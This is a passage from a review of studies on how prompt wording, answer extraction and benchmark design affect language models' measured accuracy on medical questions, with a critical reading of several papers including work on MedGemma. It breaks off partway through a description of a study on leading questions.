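*The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* (2026) tested 12 open models on extracting symptoms from health records. No prompting strategy was consistently best, and the differences were small, with the most noticeable gains in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen3 8B got the best result with a prompt that assigned it no role. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no benefit from telling a model that it was an eye specialist.

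### A prompt that suited only one model

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering in consistency and reliability with the evidence-based guideline for LLMs*, found a large gain for GPT-4 and losses for weaker models using the same prompts. They took 34 recommendations from an American guideline on knee osteoarthritis and asked models how strong the evidence for each one was, on a scale from 1 (expert consensus only) to 4 (strong). Each model rated every recommendation five times with each of four prompts:

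- The plain prompt gave the recommendation and the scale.
- The step-by-step prompt added only an instruction to work step by step.
- The guided prompt spelled out the steps.
- The "reflection of thoughts" prompt had the model imagine three experts who reason separately, discuss their answers, go back over earlier steps and agree.

The prompt that used imaginary experts did best on the web version of GPT-4, whose answers matched the guideline 62.9% of the time. The plain prompt was best for four of the five versions of GPT-3.5. Google's Bard did best with the step-by-step prompt, at 44.1%.

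GPT-4's gain varied with the strength of the evidence. On the eight recommendations with strong evidence, it matched the guideline 30% of the time with the plain prompt and 77.5% with the three-expert prompt. On the sixteen with limited evidence, the plain prompt did slightly better, at 82.5% to 75%. GPT-4 seems to have answered "limited" too readily with the plain prompt, and the longer prompt partly corrected this.

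Always answering "limited" would match 16 of the 34 recommendations, or 47%. Only six of the 36 combinations of model and prompt did better. One of the six used a version of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the guideline's own recommendations and reasons, so its score of 55.3% is not a fair test. Some low scores reflect missing answers. For example, at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 gave no rating in 81.1% of its replies to the step-by-step prompt.

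### Rated answers and advice on seeking care

The largest apparent gains tend to come when people rate open-ended answers. Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care*, tested a template called SMART on 24 questions about head and neck surgery. The template states who is asking, what they want, what role the model should play and what kind of language it should use, followed by the question. For a patient's question, it states that the asker is a patient who wants clear language for a non-expert.

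ChatGPT-4o answered each question once with the template and once without it. Three senior surgeons then rated all the answers without knowing the purpose of the study. They gave up to five points each for accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness, for a maximum of 30.

| Type of question | Median without template | Median with template |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical scenarios (8) | 25 | 28 |
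| Theory (8) | 23 | 25 |
| Patients' questions (8) | 24 | 28 |
| All (24) | 24 | 27.5 |

The study's strengths are that the raters were blinded and that the surgeons who wrote the questions did not design the template. But accuracy accounts for only five of the 30 points, and its median rose only from 4 to 4.5. The template also specifies whether the answer is for a surgeon, a trainee or a patient, while the plain question does not. An answer suited to its reader deserves a higher rating, but part of the gain comes from that extra information.

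In one throat cancer scenario, the plain answer listed surgery, radiotherapy and chemoradiotherapy, while the SMART answer recommended radiotherapy first. A surgeon may well find the SMART answer more useful, but a definite recommendation can also be wrong. In the plain answers, 19 of 109 references (17.4%) did not exist, compared with 10 of 85 (11.8%) in the SMART answers. That difference could be due to chance, and Vaira and colleagues consider even the lower rate too high for clinical use.

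*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 real descriptions of symptoms that people had posted on an "ask the doctor" website. Two physicians agreed that 2 of the cases needed emergency care, 30 needed a non-urgent appointment and 13 needed only self-care. Each model classified every case ten times with each of three prompts.

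The plain prompt defined the three options and asked for one. The other two drew on psychological theories of how people decide under uncertainty. The "recognition-primed" prompt asked whether the case resembled a familiar one, what people usually do in such cases and whether that would work here. The "data-frame" prompt had the model form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit and compare it with alternatives. Average accuracy was 63.3% with the plain prompt, 67.6% with the recognition-primed one and 66.7% with the data-frame one.

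Nearly all of the average gain came from the self-care cases, as these results for the recognition-primed prompt suggest:

| Model | All cases, plain | All cases, recognition-primed | Self-care cases, plain | Self-care cases, recognition-primed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 72.7% | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 64.0% | 71.1% | 5.4% | 33.1% |
| o3 | 70.7% | 75.1% | 13.1% | 35.4% |
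| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0% | 53.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

In 88% of their errors, the models gave advice that was too urgent. The new prompts made most models more likely to recommend staying at home, but some then did worse on cases that needed more care. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the cases that needed an appointment. With the data-frame prompt, it also failed to recommend emergency care in 4 of its 20 runs on the two emergencies. Two cases are too few to establish how often that would happen, but missing an emergency is the error that matters most to a patient.

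Always advising a non-urgent appointment would score 66.7%, about the same as the average with either new prompt. It is also unclear whether the psychological theories behind the new prompts affected the scores, because both prompts asked for a written analysis before the answer and the plain prompt didn't. Including an ordinary step-by-step prompt would have made the comparison fairer. The scores fit the simpler explanation that writing an analysis helped, since the recognition-primed prompt added an average of 6.1 points for the five models without built-in reasoning and 2.7 for the five with it. Kopka and Feufel found larger improvements in the reasoning models in their regression analysis, but they measured them as odds ratios, which can rank gains differently from percentage points.

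### What separates the gains from the losses

Several of the largest gains came where models started with low scores, such as GPT-3.5 on the Taiwanese exams and Gemini on choosing tests. A low starting score leaves room for a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. GPT-5.2 Thinking started at 52.0% on care-seeking advice and gained about a point, and GPT-3.5 started at 54.0% on Patel and colleagues' clinical questions and gained less than one.

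The prompt also has to supply something the model lacks, and the type of task affects whether it can. Telling a model to think carefully won't give it a fact it doesn't know, which probably explains the flat results on exam questions. Prompts have more effect on tasks that require a judgement about where to draw a line, such as how many tests to order, how much evidence counts as strong or when symptoms can wait. These judgements depend partly on convention, and a prompt can shift a model's habits. GEPA's gains on spotting errors in medical notes came about in much the same way. Because such a shift can fix one type of error by adding another, evaluations should measure both types.

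Prompts can matter even more when the task is to apply written rules. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (2026) compares models with an existing clinical system that assesses patients. GPT-4o's agreement with the system ranged from 1.8% to 84.8% depending on the prompt, and was highest with chain-of-thought prompting.

Stronger models usually gain less from engineered prompts because they already do much of what the prompts ask. On the MSD cases, engineered prompts mostly lowered GPT-4o's scores and mostly raised Llama's. But a model must be able to follow a complicated prompt to benefit from it, and the prompt with three imaginary experts helped GPT-4 and not GPT-3.5. Built-in reasoning does not always remove the benefit. In *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (2025), reasoning-capable models averaged 73.2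 points when told to monitor their own thinking and 64.8 with a plain prompt.

The measured effect of a prompt also depends on how answers are scored. A clearer or better organised reply does not raise a multiple-choice score, but human raters score it higher, so a gain of 3.5 points on a 30-point quality scale is not comparable to a gain in accuracy.

### How small tests produce gains

Dymm and Goldenholz (2026), in *Prompting is All You Need*, report that a five-step prompt raised adherence to stroke guidelines from 83.3% to 100% for GPT-4o and o3, and cut unsafe recommendations from 16.7% to zero. The test ran the two models on three cases, so each of those improvements is a change in one answer out of six. The share of answers that graded the guideline's recommendations rose from 0% to 100%, but the plain prompt had asked only "Should this patient be offered thrombolytics?" (drugs that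 dissolve clots), without requesting a grade.

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly doesn't increase the number of questions tested. Kopka and Feufel collected 13,500 answers, but from 45 cases. On the Taiwanese midterm, GPT-4's gain of 3.2 points has a p-value of 0.002 because its five runs under each prompt gave similar scores. That is good evidence that the gain would reappear on the same 100 questions, but much weaker evidence about a different exam, since the gain amounts to about three questions.

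Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test questions adds a second problem, the upward bias that Medprompt's designers guarded against, and it is much larger in small tests. For equally good prompts with a true accuracy *p* and unrelated errors, the best observed score on *n* questions exceeds *p* by about *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *c* is 1.16 for five prompts and 1.87 for twenty. At a true accuracy of 80%, the gain from luck alone is:

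| Questions | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7.8 points | 12.4 points |
| 148 | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,273 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |

These figures are smaller in practice because different prompts miss some of the same questions, but GPT-4o's 2.7-point gain on the Portuguese exam could still come from picking the best of five prompts. Wang and colleagues' 62.9% is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 36 combinations tested on the same 34 recommendations. However, the gap on the strong recommendations looks too wide to be luck.

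The remedy is to test the chosen prompt on held-out questions, as Medprompt did, and some clinical studies have done this. In *Performance of Generative Pretrained Transformer on the National Medical Licensing Examination*, researchers in Japan refined their prompts on the country's 116th licensing exam and then tested them on the 117th. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers built prompts from blocks of text, such as a medical expert role and advice to check each diagnosis against the case. They kept the combination that did best on one part of the cases and used it on the rest. Testing on unseen cases removes the bias from picking the best-scoring prompt, but a score on 20 such cases would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

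## Prompts that sharply lower a score, and why

A bad prompt can lower a score by more than a good one usually raises it. In the Stanford comparison, Llama 3.3 70B scored 8.2 points below its baseline with one optimised prompt, and work from 2026 reports losses of up to 27 points. In some cases the model did answer worse, but in others it probably answered about as well as before, and the evaluator's software misread the answer or compared it with the wrong letter.

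Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report the largest losses in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*. They tested the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, on the 4,183 questions in the MedMCQA development set and 1,000 from PubMedQA. They set the temperature to 0 and limited each reply to 256 tokens (under 200 words). Their software took the first valid letter in a reply as the answer and marked the reply wrong if it found none.

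The 4B model gave these results on MedMCQA:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (asks for the letter only) | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
| Step by step | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three examples without reasoning | 35.7% | 76.0% |

The correct answer is A on 32.2% of these questions, so a program that always answered A would score 32.2%.

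### Examples that push a model towards one letter

Adding three solved questions to the direct prompt lowered the score by 11.9 points, or about 500 questions. The model then answered A three times out of four and scored 3.5 points more than the program that always answers A. Three examples are unlikely to have removed medical knowledge, so they probably changed how the model chose a letter. Bare examples also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score in the small replication of Medprompt.

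Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the model picked up accidental patterns from the examples. The obvious test would use examples whose correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters. They describe such a set, along with random examples, examples from the same specialty and two other orderings, but report no scores for any of them.

They also measure the model's preference for certain letters as the average gap between how often it picks a letter and how often that letter is correct. With this answer key, the average can't exceed 0.39, even for a model that always gives the same letter. They report 0.472 for the prompt with bare examples, so something in that calculation is wrong, and the plain shares in the table are easier to trust.

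### Step-by-step replies that ran out of room

Switching from the direct prompt to the step-by-step prompt turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right. The net loss was 238 questions, or 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, which is too large a drop to be due to chance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan's explanation is that MedGemma learned medical reasoning during training and that spelling out the steps overrides it. They describe replies in which the model names the right idea and then reasons its way to a wrong answer. Asked which drug treats acute gout, it identified colchicine, then weighed side effects and chose allopurinol, which is the wrong drug during an attack.

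One paper's first example suggests that a step-by-step prompt can lower a score because the reply is cut off before the model reaches an answer. In the example, a baby has a white, curd-like patch in the mouth that leaves a red area when rubbed, and the correct answer is candidiasis, option D. With the direct prompt, the model answered D. With the step-by-step prompt, it discussed the options in order, beginning with "A) Tuberculosis", which it considered rare in children. The reply hit the 256-token limit before it reached a conclusion, and the software recorded A.

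A rule that takes the first valid letter tends to record A for any reply that starts by discussing option A, even if the reply would have ended with D. This would also help explain why the share of A answers rose from 45.9% to 52.3%. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that extraction can't be to blame because the software failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of the step-by-step replies. But that figure includes only replies with no letter at all, so the reply about the white patch counts as a success. The share of replies that reached the limit would be more useful, but they don't report it. More than 90% of the failures they sampled were longer than 500 characters, but they don't say how long the successful replies were.

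The counts also don't match the scores. The four possible outcomes (both prompts right, both wrong, only the first right, only the second right) add up to 4,183, but they imply scores of 54.1% and 48.4%, not 47.6% and 41.9%. The gap between the prompts is the same either way, but at least one set of figures is wrong by about 270 questions.

### Reading the probabilities instead of the reply

Sadanandan and Behzadan also skipped the written reply, as Correa-Guillén and colleagues had done. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token and took the most probable letter as its answer, a method they call cloze scoring. The 4B model scored 51.8% this way, 4.2 points above its score with the direct prompt.

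At temperature 0, a written reply starts with the most probable token. If that token is a letter, both methods record the same answer. Provided the prompts were the same, the two scores can differ only on replies that began with something else, such as "The" or a formatting mark. The whole 4.2-point gain therefore comes from replies that didn't start with the letter the prompt asked for, which suggests that the gain reflects format more than medical knowledge.

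The 27B model scored 64.5% with this method on 1,000 MedMCQA questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe this as recovering 26.3 points, but they calculate that figure by subtracting the model's 38.2% score on PubMedQA. The two benchmarks have different questions and answer formats, so the difference doesn't measure the method's effect. They report no MedMCQA score for the 27B model's written replies, so readers can't calculate the real gain from their results.

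### The same models in Google's tests

Google had already published scores for these models in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), and it published new ones for the 27B model in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Sadanandan and Behzadan don't compare their results with Google's, and the gaps are large:

| Model and question set | Sadanandan and Behzadan, written replies | Sadanandan and Behzadan, probabilities | Google, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
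|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MedMCQA | 47.6% direct, 41.9% step by step | 51.8% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| 27B, MedMCQA | not reported | 64.5% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| 4B, PubMedQA | 45.8% | not reported | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| 27B, PubMedQA | 38.2% | not reported | 76.8% | 77.2% |

Google's 2025 step-by-step prompt told the model to summarise the available information, reason through the question, and end with "Final Answer:" and a letter in parentheses. On the same 4,183 MedMCQA questions, the 4B model scored 13.8 points higher with this prompt than with Sadanandan and Behzadan's step-by-step prompt, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't have to hurt MedGemma. A fixed closing phrase shows the software where to find the answer, but only if the output limit leaves the model enough room to reach it.

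Part of the gap probably comes from Google's choice of prompts. Its researchers tuned them by hand on training and validation questions, and they note that prompt changes sometimes significantly affected scores. Google's own two figures for the 27B model on MedMCQA differ by 4 points. For the higher one, Google used test-time scaling (extra computation on each answer), but the prompts also changed between the reports, so either could explain the difference.

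Neither tuning nor the token limit easily explains the PubMedQA gaps of 28 points for the 4B model and 39 for the 27B. The prompt asked for one word, which takes few tokens, and both of Sadanandan and Behzadan's results are below what always answering "yes" would score. The question sets were different (Google used the 500 test questions), but Google also trained MedGemma on PubMedQA questions, so Sadanandan and Behzadan's larger sample, which includes some of them, should have been easier. A fault in the prompt or the answer extraction seems likely, though their results don't show which.

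### Shuffled options and a stale answer key

Sadanandan and Behzadan's headline result on option order is that the 4B model changed its answer 59.1% of the time when they moved the options. That is an average over four kinds of change. In the table, the last column shows what the score would be if the software moved the options but kept the old correct letter:

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Flip rate | Expected accuracy with the old key |
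|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | | |
| Wrong options swapped, right one stays put | 47.6% | 36.1% | 47.6% |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% | 25.0% |
| All moved by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% | 17.5% |
| All moved by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% | 17.5% |

The low scores are suspicious because guessing would get about 25%. A score clearly below that requires something that makes correct answers less likely than chance.

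An answer key that was not updated after the options moved would cause this drop. Suppose the model picks the right text 47.6% of the time in any order. If every option moves by one place, the software marks all of those answers wrong. The other 52.4% of answers match the old letter about a third of the time, so the expected score is 17.5%. In a random shuffle, the right option stays in place a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 0.25 × 47.6 + 0.75 × 17.5, or 25.0%. The observed scores are close to these, and the one change that leaves the right option in place did not lower the score.

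This is an inference, but another of their experiments supports it. They asked the 4B model 1,000 questions with the answer options in four different orders, and translated each letter back to the original option before marking. The average score across the four orders was 45.1%, only a little below 47.6%.

The flip rate has a similar problem if the software compared letters rather than the options behind them. A model that always chose the same text would then be counted as changing its answer whenever that text moved to a new letter, while a model that always answered B would have a flip rate of zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan print an example of the second case, a question about arteries in the nose. The model correctly answered B, then answered B again after the right option had moved to A. They also report that on 16.9% of questions the answers were "all different" across five orderings,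 which is impossible with four options.

MedGemma is nonetheless sensitive to order. Across the four orderings in the translated test, the average agreement rate was 70%. If that is the share of the four answers matching the most common one, any two orderings would disagree on nearly half of the questions on average. So the model often changes its answer, but the changes mostly cancel out, and accuracy seems to drop by a few points, not 27. A majority vote over the four orderings scored 49.0%, 3.9 points above the average for a single ordering. That gain is about twice what voting added for GPT-4 in Medprompt, which makes sense because a less stable model has more to gain from voting.

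### Cutting the wrong half of the context

Sadanandan and Behzadan also varied the context for each PubMedQA question, giving the models different parts of the abstract:

| Text supplied with the question | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole abstract | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| None | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| First half | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| First quarter | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Last half | 44.5% | not reported |
| Background sentences only | 28.9% | 19.8% |
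| Results sentences only | 41.9% | 40.0% |

These absolute scores are too low to trust, but the pattern makes sense. The answer depends on the study's results, which come late in an abstract. The last half of the abstract gave almost as high a score as the whole, while the first half gave a lower score than no abstract. A score as low as 13.8% suggests that the 4B model mostly answered "maybe", the rarest correct answer in the set. "Maybe" would be a sensible reply to half an abstract with no results, but the benchmark gives no credit for it.

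Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude the opposite and advise developers who have to shorten a document to cut from the end, because the model "relies on opening context". In a research abstract, that would delete the part that contains the answer. The mistake seems to come from their labels. In their tables, "front-truncated" means that the front half remains, but their discussion treats the front half as the part they removed. The scores for background and results sentences confirm the meaning used in the tables.

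### Reworded instructions

Small models matter in places where a clinic has no graphics card or reliable internet connection. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, with five wordings of the instructions. The MedQA results have margins of about 7 points:

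| Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Role-play | Direct | Unreadable replies, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 44.5% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 26.5% | 48.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5% | 44.5% | 46.0% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 41.5% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50.5% | 4.7% |
| Meditron 7B | 4.0% | 26.5% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 30.5% | 22.8% |

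The largest drop among the models trained to follow instructions was Phi-3 Mini's, which lost 21.5 points when the prompt cast it as a physician taking a licensing exam. Leaving out Meditron, role-play had the lowest score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set and tied for lowest in another. But Llama 3.2 got its best PubMedQA score, 65.0%, with the role-play prompt. The results are therefore less uniform than Hariprasad's conclusion that role-play lowers accuracy for every model on every question set. Hariprasad also concludes that healthcare software should avoid role-play.

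The role may not be the problem either. The formal prompt also assigns one ("You are a medical expert"), and Phi-3 Mini did as well with it as with the original. In the shortened versions that Hariprasad prints, the role-play prompt is the only one of the five that doesn't tell the model to reply with just the letter. Without that instruction, a model can reach the 10-token reply limit before it gives the letter. One role-play reply was cut off after "The correct answer is A: Inferior v", and a slightly longer preamble would have left no letter to find.

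Phi-3 Mini produced 105 unreadable replies on MedQA across the five wordings, and it answered 43 fewer questions correctly with the role-play prompt than with the direct one. The unreadable replies could account for the entire drop if nearly all of them came from the role-play prompt, but Hariprasad doesn't break them down by wording. Some of the drop must come from wrong answers, though, because the reply about the inferior vena cava is readable and wrong, while three other wordings of the same prompt led to the right answer.

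Meditron 7B is an extreme case of format failure. Its developers trained it on medical papers and guidelines but not to follow instructions. On PubMedQA, 99% of its replies contained no "yes", "no" or "maybe", and it scored 2%. Hariprasad rightly treats this as a failure to follow instructions, since the score gives almost no information about how much medicine the model knows.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, changed the wording of the questions themselves. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, and the other rearranged or rephrased sentences. Alkaeed tested two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and three medical ones (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on 100 MedMCQA samples.

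Alkaeed writes that models often "break down" when sentences change, but the largest drop on any measure was 8 points. The measures are also not accuracy. Two of them compare the text of replies for similarity, one counts valid replies and one counts replies that follow the instructions:

| Model | Valid replies, original | Valid replies, synonyms | Valid replies, rearranged | Instructions followed, original | Instructions followed, rearranged |
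|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.2% | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| BioBERT | 98.1% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 97.5% | 90.1% |

In the conclusion, Alkaeed reports that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and BioBERT fell from 98–99% to 94–95%. Those figures look like the valid-reply rates, and they can't be accuracy on MedMCQA, where even Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.1% in Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. Alkaeed also doesn't explain how ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, older models designed to analyse text rather than write replies, followed written instructions. At least one "synonym" changes the meaning by replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The medical models were no more robust than the general ones, but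 the test is too weak to show much else.

In one worked example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the prompt asks for a reply with two labelled fields, "answer" and "explanation". With the original wording, the model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in the right format. After the synonym change, it gave the same diagnosis but labelled the field "My answer is". After the sentence change, it wrongly answered pulmonary oedema. Software that looked for a field called "answer" would have marked the last two replies wrong, even though the first of them gave the correct diagnosis.

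### Accurate models can be unstable, and stable models wrong

A model's flip rate and its accuracy measure different things. Gemma 2 was the most consistent of Hariprasad's models, giving the same answer under all five wordings on 127 of the 200 MedQA questions, but 77 of those 127 answers were wrong. One was propranolol, for a woman whose chest pain called for a nitrate. Gemma 2 was therefore right on 39% of the questions it answered consistently, about the same as its overall accuracy of 40%. A user who asked it the same question in several ways and got the same answer would be reassured, but the answer would be no more likely to be right.

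Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, studied the same issue on patient records. The models had to decide whether a record contains enough information to carry out a clinician's request, judge whether another model's response was correct, and find the type of multiple sclerosis in a doctor's notes. The researchers measured the flip rate by comparing a prompt with three paraphrases of it.

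On the multiple sclerosis task, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 87.3% with a flip rate of 17.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.3% with a flip rate of 7.3%. They are about equally accurate, with a gap of two notes out of 50, but GPT-OSS-20B changes its answer more than twice as often. Different prompts for Llama 3 70B also had similar accuracy but very different flip rates. Accuracy and consistency are still somewhat related, since larger models tended to be better at both.

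Kolbeinsson and colleagues then had software search for prompts that were both accurate and stable. It rated each prompt at half its accuracy minus half its flip rate. Compared with a search for accuracy alone, this lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task, but it also lowered accuracy in seven of them:

| Task and model | Accuracy and flip rate, search for accuracy only | Accuracy and flip rate, search for both |
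|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis type, GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3%, 17.1% | 88.0%, 15.6% |
| Multiple sclerosis type, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3%, 7.3% | 84.0%, 8.2% |
| Response correct, GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0%, 45.3% | 53.3%, 26.2% |
| Record sufficient, Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3%, 30.9% | 52.7%, 3.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick's result on the yes/no task in the last row shows the danger of rewarding stability. The first prompt has a rating of 0.162 (half of 0.633 minus half of 0.309) and the second has 0.246, so the search chose a prompt whose accuracy was hardly better than a coin toss. If half of the correct answers are "yes", a prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would get 0.25, higher than either. The accuracies are also uncertain because each run used only 50 examples, which seem to be the same ones that guided the search.

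Stability is still worth measuring because hospitals and software companies often rewrite prompts. But a low flip rate is good only if the model is also accurate.

### Telling a worse answer from a misread one

To a clinic that relies on the recorded letter, a misread answer does as much harm as a wrong one. The difference matters for the repair, since a better prompt can't fix an outdated answer key, and for any claim about what the model knows. These checks would have caught most of the problems above:

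1. Run a fake model through the whole test. A short program that always returns the text of the correct option should score 100% under every ordering and every prompt format. If it scores 0% after the options move, the answer key didn't move with them.
2. Count the replies that hit the token limit, separately for each prompt, and rerun those with a higher limit. If the score recovers, the loss came from the limit. If the replies finish and are still wrong, the prompt made the answers worse.
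3. Report unreadable replies for each prompt, and don't count a reply as readable just because it contains a letter. Asking for a fixed closing phrase and reading only what follows it avoids most misreadings.
4. Read by hand a sample of the questions on which two prompts disagree, without knowing which prompt produced which reply, and compare the answer that a person would take from each one with the answer on record.
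5. Compare how often the model picks each letter with how often each letter is correct. A large excess of one letter can come from the model or from the software, and the probabilities of the four letters help to separate the two. If the model's own probabilities are balanced and the recorded answers are not, the software is the first suspect.
6. Compare the score with a program that always gives the most common answer, and with the developer's published score for the same model. Falling below the first, or 30 points below the second, is a reason to look for a bug before blaming the prompt.
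7. When measuring flips, compare the options that the model chose and not their letters, and ask each question twice with an unchanged prompt. Only flips beyond the number between those two runs are due to the new wording.

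## How patients and clinicians actually ask

The rewording tests on small models changed the instructions around a question, but patients never write such instructions. They type only the question, and it rarely looks like a benchmark item. The man with painful urination has no urine results to report and no list of four diseases to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that models do much worse on exam questions without such a list. He may also misspell a word, repeat a friend's theory or add something important in his third message.

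A user may end up with a poor answer because he left out a fact the model needed, because his wording pushed the model towards a particular answer, or because he misread or ignored a good answer. Each problem needs a different fix, but most studies measure them together.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest test of ordinary users is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people short medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might be responsible and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a Cohere model), while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

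| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

The conversations help show where the points were lost. In about half of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Even so, the models named a relevant condition at some point in roughly 65% to 75% of all conversations. Scores therefore fell by about 20 to 30 points before the model made a correct suggestion, and by another 30 to 40 between that suggestion and the participant's final answer. The second loss has little to do with how people phrased their questions. Calling it misreading is slightly unfair to the participants, who often had to choose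 among several conditions the model had named, some of them wrong.

The participants were acting out a written scenario, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is for real patients. Real patients know their symptoms firsthand and have more reason to read the reply carefully, but they may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated conversations did not predict where the human participants failed, which is a reason for caution about every study below that generated its "patient" questions with software.

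### Facts that never reach the model

An exam question supplies facts that a doctor would have to find out. *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a survey of clinical decision-making tasks, points out that a doctor meeting a patient for the first time must ask about the history and order useful tests while avoiding pointless ones. It suggests turning MedQA questions into dialogues in which the model has to request each piece of information.

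How much a missing fact matters seems to depend on the model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o stayed stable when different types of information were missing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more affected by a missing medical history. The tests include MedQA questions, which often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so GPT-4o may be less stable when a patient sends a one-line message.

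People can also leave out the request itself. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) studied questions about breast and prostate cancer screening in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*. Guidelines for such information call for the benefits and harms in numbers, along with the quality of the evidence, so that readers can decide whether to have the test. Raters scored each reply on two checklists without knowing which prompt had produced it. The established checklist, MAPPinfo, has 38 points. The newer ebmNucleus has 27 and concentrates on benefits and harms.

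In the first part of the study, the researchers wrote prompts with varying amounts of background knowledge and sent them to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. Better-informed prompts led to higher scores on both checklists. After accounting for differences between models, the prompt's level of background knowledge explained 75% of the variation in ebmNucleus scores and 19% in MAPPinfo scores. The 75% is high partly because the researchers built the better prompts around the same information that ebmNucleus checks for. Even with the best prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini got less than half of the possible points, and Le Chat did somewhat better.

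In the second part, 300 laypeople wrote their own prompts. They sent about three each, with a median length of seven words. Half first received a short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of each medical option. Without the reminder, the replies reached about 17% of the maximum score on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. With it, prompts averaged 8.2 words instead of 7.3, and scores were significantly higher on both checklists. But the reminder accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores, and the replies still fell well short of the guidelines.

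These low scores don't mean that the replies were false, because the checklists mostly count what a reply includes. The typical reply was 188 words long, while MAPPinfo was designed for brochures and websites. Participants were also told to look for information on screening in general, not on mammography or the PSA blood test. Rebitschek and colleagues estimate that this affected 18 of the 27 ebmNucleus points but only 8 of the 38 on MAPPinfo. They defend the instruction by saying that people do ask broad questions, which seems right, but the 13% is still partly a result of the task.

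Among the 151 people who got no reminder, those with more education and more experience of language models received better information. People who often used the models for health questions received worse information, which is harder to explain. Perhaps general practice with chatbots teaches people to ask for more, and a habit of asking quick health questions does not.

### Leading questions

"Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" ask for the same fact, so a reliable model should give the same answer to both. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models on such pairs. They included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Llama models, two Qwen models and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model. The procedure had five steps:

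1. The team started from 629 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of clinical trials. A small language model extracted the main treatment and condition from each review, and it managed this for 368 of them.
2. Software put each treatment and condition into 16 pairs of question templates, one positive and one negative, which made 11,776 questions. Some mention a friend, a doctor or an online article that praises or dismisses the treatment.
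3. Each model answered every question with the summaries of the review's trials in the prompt. Both questions in a pair came with the same evidence.
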